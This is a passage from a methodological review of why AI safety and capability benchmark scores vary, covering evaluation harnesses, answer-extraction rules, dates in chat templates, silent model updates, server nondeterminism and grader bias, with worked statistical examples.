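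Each package drew its own 300 questions, but random sampling would typically produce a difference of only 3 or 4 points. The packages also used different scoring methods. For example, EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of answer texts, while Inspect compared letters. Li and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed without rewriting parts of the packages. Their result shows that reproducing a score requires knowing which package was used as well as the settings.

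When a model writes a reply, a program usually has to find the answer in it. In November 2023, a user reported in the Hugging Face discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to a reading question and then invented a passage about a basketball team. The leaderboard's software scored the whole text instead of just the "10".

An extraction rule can also favour particular models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used the last valid answer in each reply instead of the first, because Llama 4 tends to reason at length before choosing an option. On BBQ, this rule raised Llama 4's accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, a different rule accepted any single capital letter as the answer, so it counted "I can determine that..." as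 option I. Two products appeared to differ by 48 points on a test of factual recall, but the gap shrank to 15 when Gringras corrected the rule.

Mistakes can also happen before the model replies. An early version of Li's software cut off the end of any prompt that was too long, including the question. The error affected long prompts with five examples most. After the team fixed this and seven other errors, some individual scores moved by as much as 51 points. On average, Yi-1.5-9B gained 3.5 points, while the other two models lost about 1 point each.

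When the program can't find an answer in a reply, the tester has to decide how to treat that reply. In Gringras's study, Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers 1.0% of the time when asked directly and 3.4% in one harness. If unreadable answers count as unsafe, the harness lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points, but if they are left out, it raised the score by 0.6 points. Counting them as failures makes sense if other software needs a usable answer, but an unreadable reply is poor evidence of bias. Leaving them out can also mislead, because a model may fail to give a clear answer mostly on the hardest questions.

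### Multiple choice and free text in "Safety Under Scaffolding"

Gringras tested whether safety scores hold when a model works inside a harness, and registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The six models were Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four safety tests were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and a test of flattery, meaning agreement with an opinion the user has expressed.

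Gringras ran every model on every test in four ways, through direct calls and in three harnesses. This crossed design had one gap, because Gringras had to discard Gemini's flattery results after finding that an older Gemini model had produced them. The main analysis used 60,112 scored answers.

A smaller experiment compared formats by having five of the models (all but Gemini) answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in free text. Higher scores are better throughout.

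| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Free text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Measured safety was therefore about 5 to 20 points higher in free text, while general knowledge, measured by MMLU, was 9 points lower. Part of the MMLU drop arose because three of the 50 questions referred to the list of choices and made no sense without it. Leaving them out reduced the drop in direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

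The format also changed the ranking on flattery. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% in free text. With 70 questions, the standard error of this 30-point reversal is about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But these two models had the smallest and largest format effects of the five, and selecting extremes tends to exaggerate a difference.

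The format effects are confounded with the grading method, as Gringras acknowledges. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the free text. Because format and grader changed together, the gaps reflect differences between two complete procedures and can't show that the models behaved more safely in one format. If the four-cell table from the first section listed formats and graders instead of models and harnesses, this design would fill two cells. Gringras could fill a third by having the judge grade the multiple-choice answers too. The fourth must stay empty because free-text replies aren't meant to contain a letter that a program could extract.

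The available checks on the judge are weak. The same judge graded the questions about AI, where the two formats gave nearly equal scores, but there were only ten questions and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points. GPT-5.2 also regraded a sample from the main study, and its labels matched 90% of the originals, but that sample included none of the free-text answers from the format experiment.

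### Three harnesses and the missing options

One of Gringras's harnesses, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The second adds a critic, another copy of the model that reviews the first answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points compared with direct calls, well within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. These results are weak evidence about commercial agents, because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs and had no access to outside information.

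The third harness, map-reduce, lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points. In this harness, the model splits a task into smaller questions, answers each one in a separate call, and then combines the results. The size of the drop depends on the mix of tests. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, raised them by 8 on the refusal test, and barely changed the average on flattery. TruthfulQA and BBQ supplied most of the questions. If each test had equal weight, the drop would be nearer 5 points.

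Gringras traced part of the drop to missing answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, half of the original prompts contained lettered options, but the options almost never reached the separate calls. Only the final call saw them again. In a follow-up experiment on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, Gringras added the options to every call:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
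|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

(The first three columns of figures count safe answers out of 200.)

The missing options probably explain much of the loss for four of the models. But the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain part of the improvement.

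Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, while free text raised them in the format experiment. The final map-reduce call had to pick a letter using notes written without sight of the choices, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than the change from multiple-choice to free-text questions.

The flattery results fit the free-text explanation even less well:

| Model | Multiple choice → free text (70 questions) | Direct → map-reduce (500 questions) |
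|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% → 60.0% | 42.5% → 45.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% → 75.0% | 49.0% → 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% → 48.6% | 34.6% → 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% → 53.6% | 32.2% → 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% → 29.3% | 11.0% → 29.8% |

Free text helped Opus more than any other model, but map-reduce lowered its score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Both changes are far larger than chance would produce over 500 questions. The average over the five models rose by only 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average would have concluded that the harness made no difference.

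Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 75% of the final answers were flattering, compared with 60% when they did not. Opus mentioned such details in half of its runs and Llama 4 in a quarter. Gringras did this analysis after the fact, and the original questions that led to such mentions may have invited more flattery anyway.

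Gringras built the study's testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the software may suit that model in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the drop remains clear.

### How a keyword grader changed the findings

The refusal test in the main study also needed a grader for free text. An earlier version of the paper used a program that searched replies for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later regraded the same replies with an AI judge, as originally planned, and the two graders agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

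Only one of five exploratory findings stayed much the same under both graders. Map-reduce reduced needless refusals by 15.3 points according to the keyword program and 13.7 according to the judge. DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under the keyword program but rose by 3.6 under the judge. In a search for harmful information in the intermediate calls, the keyword program flagged 39.3% of them and the judge 4.4%. Gringras concludes that the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings.

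One reason is that harnesses produce longer replies, and the keyword program misclassified long reasoning as partial compliance. The grader's errors depended on the harness, so a single error rate measured on direct calls would not have corrected for them. The judge also makes mistakes, so its results are better evidence but not conclusive.

### Three small models in 612 combinations

Besides comparing packages, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment inside their own harness. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five tests related to safety, and varied the prompt template, the randomness setting, the number of examples and the scoring method. This gave 612 combinations of model, test and settings. For the four tests that allow written replies, they divided up the variation in the resulting scores:

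| Test | Model | Settings | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% |
| ToxiGen (recognising hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% |

The settings explained more variation than the choice of model on every test except TruthfulQA. Interactions, both between model and settings and among the settings themselves, explained even more. The three models are similar in size, which keeps the model's share low, and adding a much better or worse model would raise it. On XSTest, the gap between settings and model was also much smaller under another standard way of dividing the variation.

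These percentages are very different from those in "Safety Under Scaffolding", where the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance. Most of the difference arises because Gringras analysed single answers, each either safe or unsafe, while Li analysed scores averaged over nearly 300 questions. Most of the variance among single answers lies between questions, and even the 7.3-point drop under map-reduce accounts for less than half a percent of the total. Averaging cancels out most of the variation between questions, so the settings account for a larger share of what remains in Li's scores. A setting can therefore explain little of the variance in single answers and still change a model's score by a large amount.

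Li and colleagues also counted how often a change of settings reversed the order of two models. On XSTest, different settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models. On TruthfulQA, the two models in one pair each led in about half of the 48 combinations of settings, with the less frequent winner ahead in 48% of them. Switching the scoring method caused some of these reversals. The figure fell to 36% when only written replies were scored, and no pair changed order when the software compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

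The count of reversals includes any difference in score, however small, so some reversals between nearly equal models must be due to chance. Larger models were steadier on some tests but not others. Across four basic combinations of settings, Qwen's XSTest score varied by 35 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and by 7 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the range was 49 points in the smaller version and 63 in the larger one.

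### Evidence for small or inconsistent effects

Several results suggest that wording matters less than the early papers implied. Epoch AI tested different prompts and found no significant effect, and it says the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests. It adds that developers' scores on the 198-question science test match those from independent runs, even though the software packages word the instructions differently.

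*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in early results to the rigid rules that scoring programs used to extract answers. If a new prompt leads a model to phrase a correct answer differently, the program may miss it and the score falls. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, one model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with a rigid program but varied by only 17 points with an AI judge. Among open models, using the judge raised the average correlation between rankings under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. Better extraction programs reduced the sensitivity about as much as the judge did. A judge's decisions may also depend on how its own instructions are worded, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out.

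Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *The Wording Effect*. They reworded each problem about 20 times on average without changing its answer, and gave all the versions to eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but it solved every version of only 38.2% of them.

The second figure sounds alarming mostly because it requires a correct answer to every version. A model with a 95% chance of solving each of 21 versions would solve all of them only 34% of the time. Rewording may therefore have barely changed Phi-4's average accuracy. The paper also reports that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain when problems are reworded, but a model that is already right 93% of the time has few wrong answers left to correct.

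The eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording reduced correct answers the most. This is more useful for comparing models, because that part of the effect shifts their scores together. Sclar and colleagues found that models agreed much less about formats, so giving all models the same wording may protect a comparison better than giving them the same format.

Results are less clear for tests of misaligned behaviour. A five-day project in 2026 rephrased prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models. The effects were inconsistent across models and tests, and results were not reliably steadier with more capable models or milder changes of wording. The clearest pattern was that hypothetical framing increased flattery, mainly in weaker models. In the flattery test, rephrasing changed most models' scores more than rerunning the original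 prompt did.

The project used only two or three original prompts per test and ran each variation four times. For a yes-or-no score, eight replies (two prompts, four runs each) give a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so the project could easily have missed effects as large as those in "Safety Under Scaffolding". In one larger safety benchmark, discussed in the section after next, wording accounted for a small share of the variance.

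### When a format change affects the ranking

If a new format changes model A's score by *a* points and model B's by *b*, the gap between them changes by *b* − *a*. The ranking reverses if this change works against the leader and exceeds the original gap. The average effect of a format is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a comparison, as the following results from Gringras's study show:

| Change | Effect on individual models | Largest change in a gap |
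|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice to free text, MMLU | −11.0 to −7.0 | 4 points |
| Multiple choice to free text, BBQ | +3.3 to +9.2 | 6 points |
| Using the last answer, not the first, BBQ | +16.3 for Llama 4, little for others | about 16 points |
| Multiple choice to free text, flattery | +2.9 to +32.9 | 30 points |
| Direct calls to map-reduce, flattery | −16.8 to +18.8 | 36 points |

On MMLU, all the models scored lower with free text than with multiple choice, by similar amounts, probably because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. With 50 questions, the 4-point spread could be noise. Using free text for every model would give nearly the same ranking as using multiple choice for every model, but using multiple choice for only some models would raise their scores by about 9 points relative to the rest.

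On BBQ, free text also raised every score, but the models all finished close to 100%, within 2.5 points of one another. GPT-5.2 rose from last place to a tie for third because it had the most room to improve. A change that raises every model's score can therefore still alter their ranking when scores approach the top of the scale.

The gaps changed most where the models answered in different ways. Llama 4 reasons before answering, so a rule that extracts the first or last answer affects it far more than a model that replies with a single letter. Testers can look for such cases by reading a few dozen raw replies from each model, which is how Gringras found the faulty extraction rule.

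A format change adds only noise if, for every model, it turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. An average over all models can hide exceptions. Map-reduce changed nearly 31% of the scores on the questions about AI, while the average fell by only 0.8 points. But Opus gained 10.8 points, so the change was more than noise for that model.

As with test days in the second section, adding questions doesn't reduce an advantage that a single template gives one model. A tester can draw six templates at random and use each for a sixth of the questions, giving both models the same template on each question. This cuts the error from the template by more than half without adding questions.

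## Run dates, changed models and serving conditions, from 2023

A tester can keep the prompt, harness and grader the same and still get a different score a month later, because the provider may have changed the model or the way it runs.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same questions. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on one task, saying whether a number is prime, fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

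All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a further test with 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March version called almost every number prime, and its June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The article concludes that the models were mostly guessing, and that the updates had changed their guess rather than removed an ability.

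On Chen and colleagues' revised test of 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The newsletter's composites had no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the March score weak evidence of skill at identifying primes.

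The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. The June version did not follow it and gave only an answer, so the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without the instruction, the score fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so most of the 33-point drop came from an interaction between the model version and the prompt.

On a programming task, a reply counted as correct only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had started adding text around its code. A post in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, cites a rescoring of 50 problems that raised the June version's accepted solutions from 5 to 35, compared with 26 for the March version. With 50 problems, the difference between 26 and 35 may be due to chance, but the scoring rule caused the apparent drop in performance.

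The study is weak evidence that GPT-4 became less capable but good evidence that its behaviour changed. On a second number task, 67.6% of its answers differed between March and June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice, its answers differed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. For a test of flattery or refusals, a change in behaviour matters even if the model's abilities stay the same. But the size of the change depends heavily on the task. According to Chen and colleagues, *ChatLog* (2023), which put 1,000 questions to ChatGPT every day from March 2023, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

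### What a run date can stand for

OpenAI still offered both versions when Chen and colleagues compared them, so anyone could query the two on the same day. Often a tester has only a model's name and the date of the run, and the date can stand for several different changes:

| What changes | How long it may last | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | Until the next update | One model |
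| System prompt or default setting | Days or weeks | One provider's product |
| Routing to another model or server | Hours to weeks, sometimes for only some requests | One model |
| Serving fault | Hours to weeks | Models on the faulty machines |
| Server load | Minutes | Any hosted model, each differently |
| Date written into the prompt | One day | Models whose prompt contains a date, each differently |

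A model can change while its name stays the same. Kaplan gives a possible example, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. They used a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. Wrong routing or labelling can also spoil part of a data set. Gringras discarded Gemini results because an older model had produced them.

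Testing two models on the same day cancels only the shifts that affect both equally (see the second section). Most of the changes in the table affect a single model or provider, or affect each model differently, so they are interactions between model and day.

### Dates written into the prompt

Many open models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. Templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, usually the current one, before the user's message, so the same test sends a slightly different prompt each day.

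In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of the date by giving six open models 96 items from each of four tests, covering knowledge, school maths, instruction following and programming. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a rerun with the same date reproduced every reply exactly. Changing only the date, from one plausible day between 2024 and 2026 to another, switched a median of 6.6% of items between right and wrong. Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled out.

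Out of 96 items, 6.6% is about six. If each switch is equally likely to help or hurt, six switches typically leave a net change of about two items, or 2 points, which is close to what Zahran and colleagues found. In a test ten times as long, about 63 items would switch and the net change would be about six items, or 0.7 points. For these models, most of the date's effect on accuracy therefore looks like noise that a longer test would reduce, rather than a batch effect that shifts every item the same way. The switching is still a problem for researchers who study which questions a model gets wrong.

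Changing the date in the prompt by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items, about as many as processing the prompts in groups of 8 instead of 32. None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. In one public leaderboard's records, a Llama model's prompts from 27 September 2024 carry the date 26 July 2024, the template's default when it receives no date. Zahran and colleagues also checked 16 conference papers that used such models. Thirteen named the type of graphics chip, but none gave the date in the prompt.

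On 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate.

### Random dates and extreme dates

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, report larger differences. They ran nine open models with the date set to each day of 2024 and compared each model's scores on its best and worst dates. On GPQA, a hard science test, the gap averaged 3.8 points and reached 6.1. On a general knowledge test, changing the date from 26 to 27 June swapped the top two models and moved another from fifth place to third.

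Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from how they summarise differences between dates. If a model's accuracy varies between dates with a standard deviation of 1 point, two dates chosen at random differ by 1.1 points on average, but the best and worst of 365 dates differ by nearly 6. The 6-point gap on GPQA is therefore compatible with a typical difference of about 1 point between two days.

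Zahran and colleagues' own data show the same contrast. For their extreme comparison, they added the six dates that most changed each model's output and took the most different pair:

| Pair of dates | Items that switched: median, largest | Change in accuracy: median, largest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.6%, 23.7% | 2.3, 5.0 points |
| Most different | 12.0%, 33.3% | 6.2, 24.0 points |

(The medians and largest values are over 24 combinations of model and test.)

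The average over random pairs measures the error a tester risks by running on whatever day is convenient, and the most different pair measures how far someone could move a score by choosing the date after seeing the results. Neither study found a plausible date that generally raised or lowered scores across models. In the 2024 data, a date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

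Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting the date, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing it where possible. Either makes a result easier to reproduce, but a fixed date may still happen to suit one model. A tester who controls the template can instead spread the items over several fixed dates, as with prompt templates in the previous section. The result is then still reproducible but depends less on any one date.

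Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than server settings, but the evidence for this is weak. For one model on one test, accuracy varied by 0.78% of its mean across dates and by 0.61% across eight group sizes, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

With a hosted model, the tester usually cannot set the hidden date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three tests twice a day for seven consecutive days in December 2025. Each day's two runs gave identical scores, but scores on GPQA varied by up to 4% between days. They attribute this to the date in the prompt. The identical reruns rule out most ordinary noise, but each date occurred on only one day, so the date's effect cannot be separated from that of anything else OpenAI may have changed overnight.

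### The same political questions for 30 days

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, followed hosted models for longer, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He used the ordinary chat interfaces to ask five chatbot configurations to score 40 past presidential actions from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. He ran each prompt twice in a row every day.

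On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20. The extra difference could come from daily drift or from the order of the questions, which was the same for both runs on a given day but changed every day. Vasilyev thinks the order is the more likely cause, since a day's news should hardly change the assessment of an old policy, but the design cannot confirm this.

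He could have separated the two causes by using the same order all month for one daily run and a fresh random order for the other. Comparing the fixed-order runs across days would then show the effect of time, and comparing the two runs within a day would show the effect of order. A third run, repeating one of the two prompts, would measure the noise in both comparisons.

The slower change over the month is better evidence of drift. For every chatbot except Mistral's, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart. Mistral's answers changed much more. The order of the questions can't explain this, since it differed between any two days, even consecutive ones.

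Vasilyev also identified three changes in the services:

- On 27 September, Mistral moved his account to a new interface. Average confidence in the scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the comments explaining the scores became about three times as long.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 said its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
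- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers. The share of zero scores rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at another, from no more than 2.5% at other times.

The evidence is strongest for the Mistral change, because a visible interface change coincided with a lasting shift in the answers. Vasilyev chose the unusual Opus days after looking at the data, which exaggerates their difference from other days. He therefore also compared all days before the release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Someone who tested Opus 5 only on the unusual days would have described a noticeably more cautious model. Running Gemini on the same days would not have corrected this, but comparing the two Opus settings would have been much safer, because they changed together.

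### Providers' accounts of faults

Outsiders can rarely find out why a service changed, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in unusual detail. A routing error that began on 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a compiler bug, could make the program discard the most likely next word.

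If misrouted requests score 20 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2. The usual standard error may not account for this effect, because after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a tester's errors could cluster in particular conversations or runs.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because the evaluations were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Noise alone makes small faults hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop in a model that normally scores 70%, a tester needs about 3,700 independent conversations from before the fault and another 3,700 from after it.

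The faults also depended on how customers reached the model. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described changes that reduced the quality of its coding product, Claude Code, but didn't affect the API, the interface through which programs call a model directly. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used less reasoning by default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, after weeks of tests had shown no decline, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. It removed the instruction four days later because one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

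### Server load and rounding

Even without faults or updates, a hosted model's replies to the same prompt can vary when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests from different users. Engineers call these groups batches, but this section uses "group" to avoid confusion with batches of measurements.

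Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers often add numbers in a different order when the number of requests processed together changes. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given group of requests and still give a user different results, because the user doesn't control which other requests are in the group.

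According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. When the laboratory made the calculation independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 replies were the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that this variation is worst in reasoning models, because small differences have longer to grow over their long chains of thought.

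The remedy can slow servers, which gives providers a reason not to adopt it. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server that handled 931 tokens (pieces of words) per second slowed to about 415 when one of its 11 requests required repeatable output. *BlockLock* (November 2026) proposes a method with less overhead, based on groups of fixed size, but states that current serving systems still do not provide reproducibility.

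Rounding differences probably change individual replies more than average scores, because there is no obvious reason why they would make right answers more or less likely. Anthropic's compiler bug was an exception, since it gave completely wrong results, though only for certain group sizes and model configurations.

Repeatable output doesn't make a score accurate. GPT-5.1's reruns were identical, but its scores differed from day to day, so a tester who estimated the error from those reruns would have wrongly put it at zero.

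### Detecting a changed model

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect a model change than repeating a full evaluation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test. The tester collects replies at the start and again later, then calculates whether an unchanged model could plausibly have produced both sets.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. Low temperatures make these prompts very sensitive, because the program divides each word's internal score by the temperature before converting it into a probability. Suppose two words each have a probability of 50%, and an update raises one word's score by 0.14. At a temperature of 1, that word's probability rises only to 53%. At 0.1, it rises to 80%, which a tester could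 easily detect by comparing a hundred one-word replies from before the update with a hundred from after it. However, the tester has to find suitable prompts for each model, and may have to find new ones after each change, so *Behavioral Fingerprints* proposes a fixed set of prompts for all models instead.

Some providers also report token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of these probabilities for 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found apparent unannounced changes, including in open models. Two providers declined to give details about suspected changes, and one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. For an open model, a tester can also compare the provider's replies with those of a trusted copy, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

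These tests can show that something changed, but not whether the model now flatters users more. The tester can find that out only by repeating the behavioural test and knowing how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan measures this variation by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference.

Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Testing only the default setting could therefore miss a large change in the model.

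### A new model against an old model's stored scores

Developers often compare a new model's scores with those they recorded for its predecessor months earlier. Suppose the old model scored 70 on the flattery test in March, with 2,000 conversations, and the new model scores 76 in December. The 6-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7, but the gap includes the effects of everything else that changed since March as well as the difference between the models.

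The tester now reruns the old model on the same day in December, and it scores 73:

| | March | December |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 73 |
| New model | | 76 |

Under December's conditions, the new model leads by 3 points, again with an interval of about ±2.7. The old model scored 3 points higher (±2.8) in the rerun without any intended change, so half the original gap may be unrelated to the new model.

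Averaging the old model's two scores when they don't differ significantly would bring half of any real drift back into the comparison, in return for a small gain in precision. The lack of a significant difference can be poor evidence that nothing changed. With 500 conversations per run, the same 3-point rise would have an interval of ±5.6 points, which includes both no change and a rise of 8 points.

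Running both models on the same day still samples the interaction between model and day only once, so it is better to spread both models' conversations over several days, as in the second section.

The tester also needs to know why the old model's score rose. If the scores of other unchanged models also rose by about 3 points, the harness, the grader or another shared condition probably changed. If only the old model's score rose, its provider may have updated it, and the rerun would then compare the new model with the current service, not with the model from March.

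If the provider has retired the old model, the tester needs a reference model that stayed unchanged and was run in both months. If the reference model's score rose from 60 to 62, subtracting those 2 points reduces the gap from 6 points to 4. The interval around the gap widens to ±4.1, and the tester has to assume that the old model's score would also have risen by 2 points.

Testers can check this assumption by using several reference models. If three of them changed by +2, +5 and −1 points, the average correction would still be 2 points, but the old model's own shift could easily have been 3 points higher or lower. An open reference model run on the tester's own machine won't change unnoticed, but it can't be used to detect changes at the provider. A model hosted by the same provider can be used for that, though the provider may update it.

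Before a model is retired, testers should ideally run it beside its successor for several days and save the full prompts, dates, settings and replies. A tester who has only the old scores and no reference should report both dates and describe the gap as a difference between two complete test runs. If the old replies were saved, today's grader can score them alongside the new model's. This removes the effect of a changed grader, such as a human rater who has become harsher, but the old replies still come from March's serving conditions.

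## Graders that differ or drift, from 2023

Saved replies stay the same, but a different grader can give them different scores. This distorts a comparison when the grader's mistakes depend on the model. Suppose two models each correct the user in 70% of conversations in the flattery test. An AI judge recognises 95% of model A's corrections and mistakes 5% of its flattering replies for corrections. Model B words its corrections more gently, so the judge recognises only 80% of them, and it mistakes 10% of B's flattering replies for corrections. The expected scores are then:

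- Model A: 70% × 0.95 + 30% × 0.05 = 68%
- Model B: 70% × 0.80 + 30% × 0.10 = 59%

The models behave equally well, and the whole 9-point gap comes from the judge. If the judge graded B's replies as accurately as A's, both models would score 68%. A real gap of 10 points would then appear as 9, and the ranking would still be correct. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it compares two models fairly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a similar example for attacks that try to make a model misbehave, in which two equally safe systems appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time.

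Using different scoring rules for different kinds of answers can have the same effect. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, used an AI judge for answerable questions and a keyword rule for unanswerable ones. Replacing the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6-sol lowered most models' scores on the answerable questions but could not affect scores on the unanswerable ones. Such a change favours models that score points by declining to answer. Grading errors can also depend on the harness, as with the keyword grader that changed four of Gringras's five findings.

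### When a new judge replaces an old one

Developers who switch to a better judge often keep the old scores. Suppose the old judge gave the old model 70 on the flattery test in March, and a new judge gives the new model 72 in December. The developer then has the new judge grade the saved replies from March:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's replies | 70 | 64 |
| New model's replies | | 72 |

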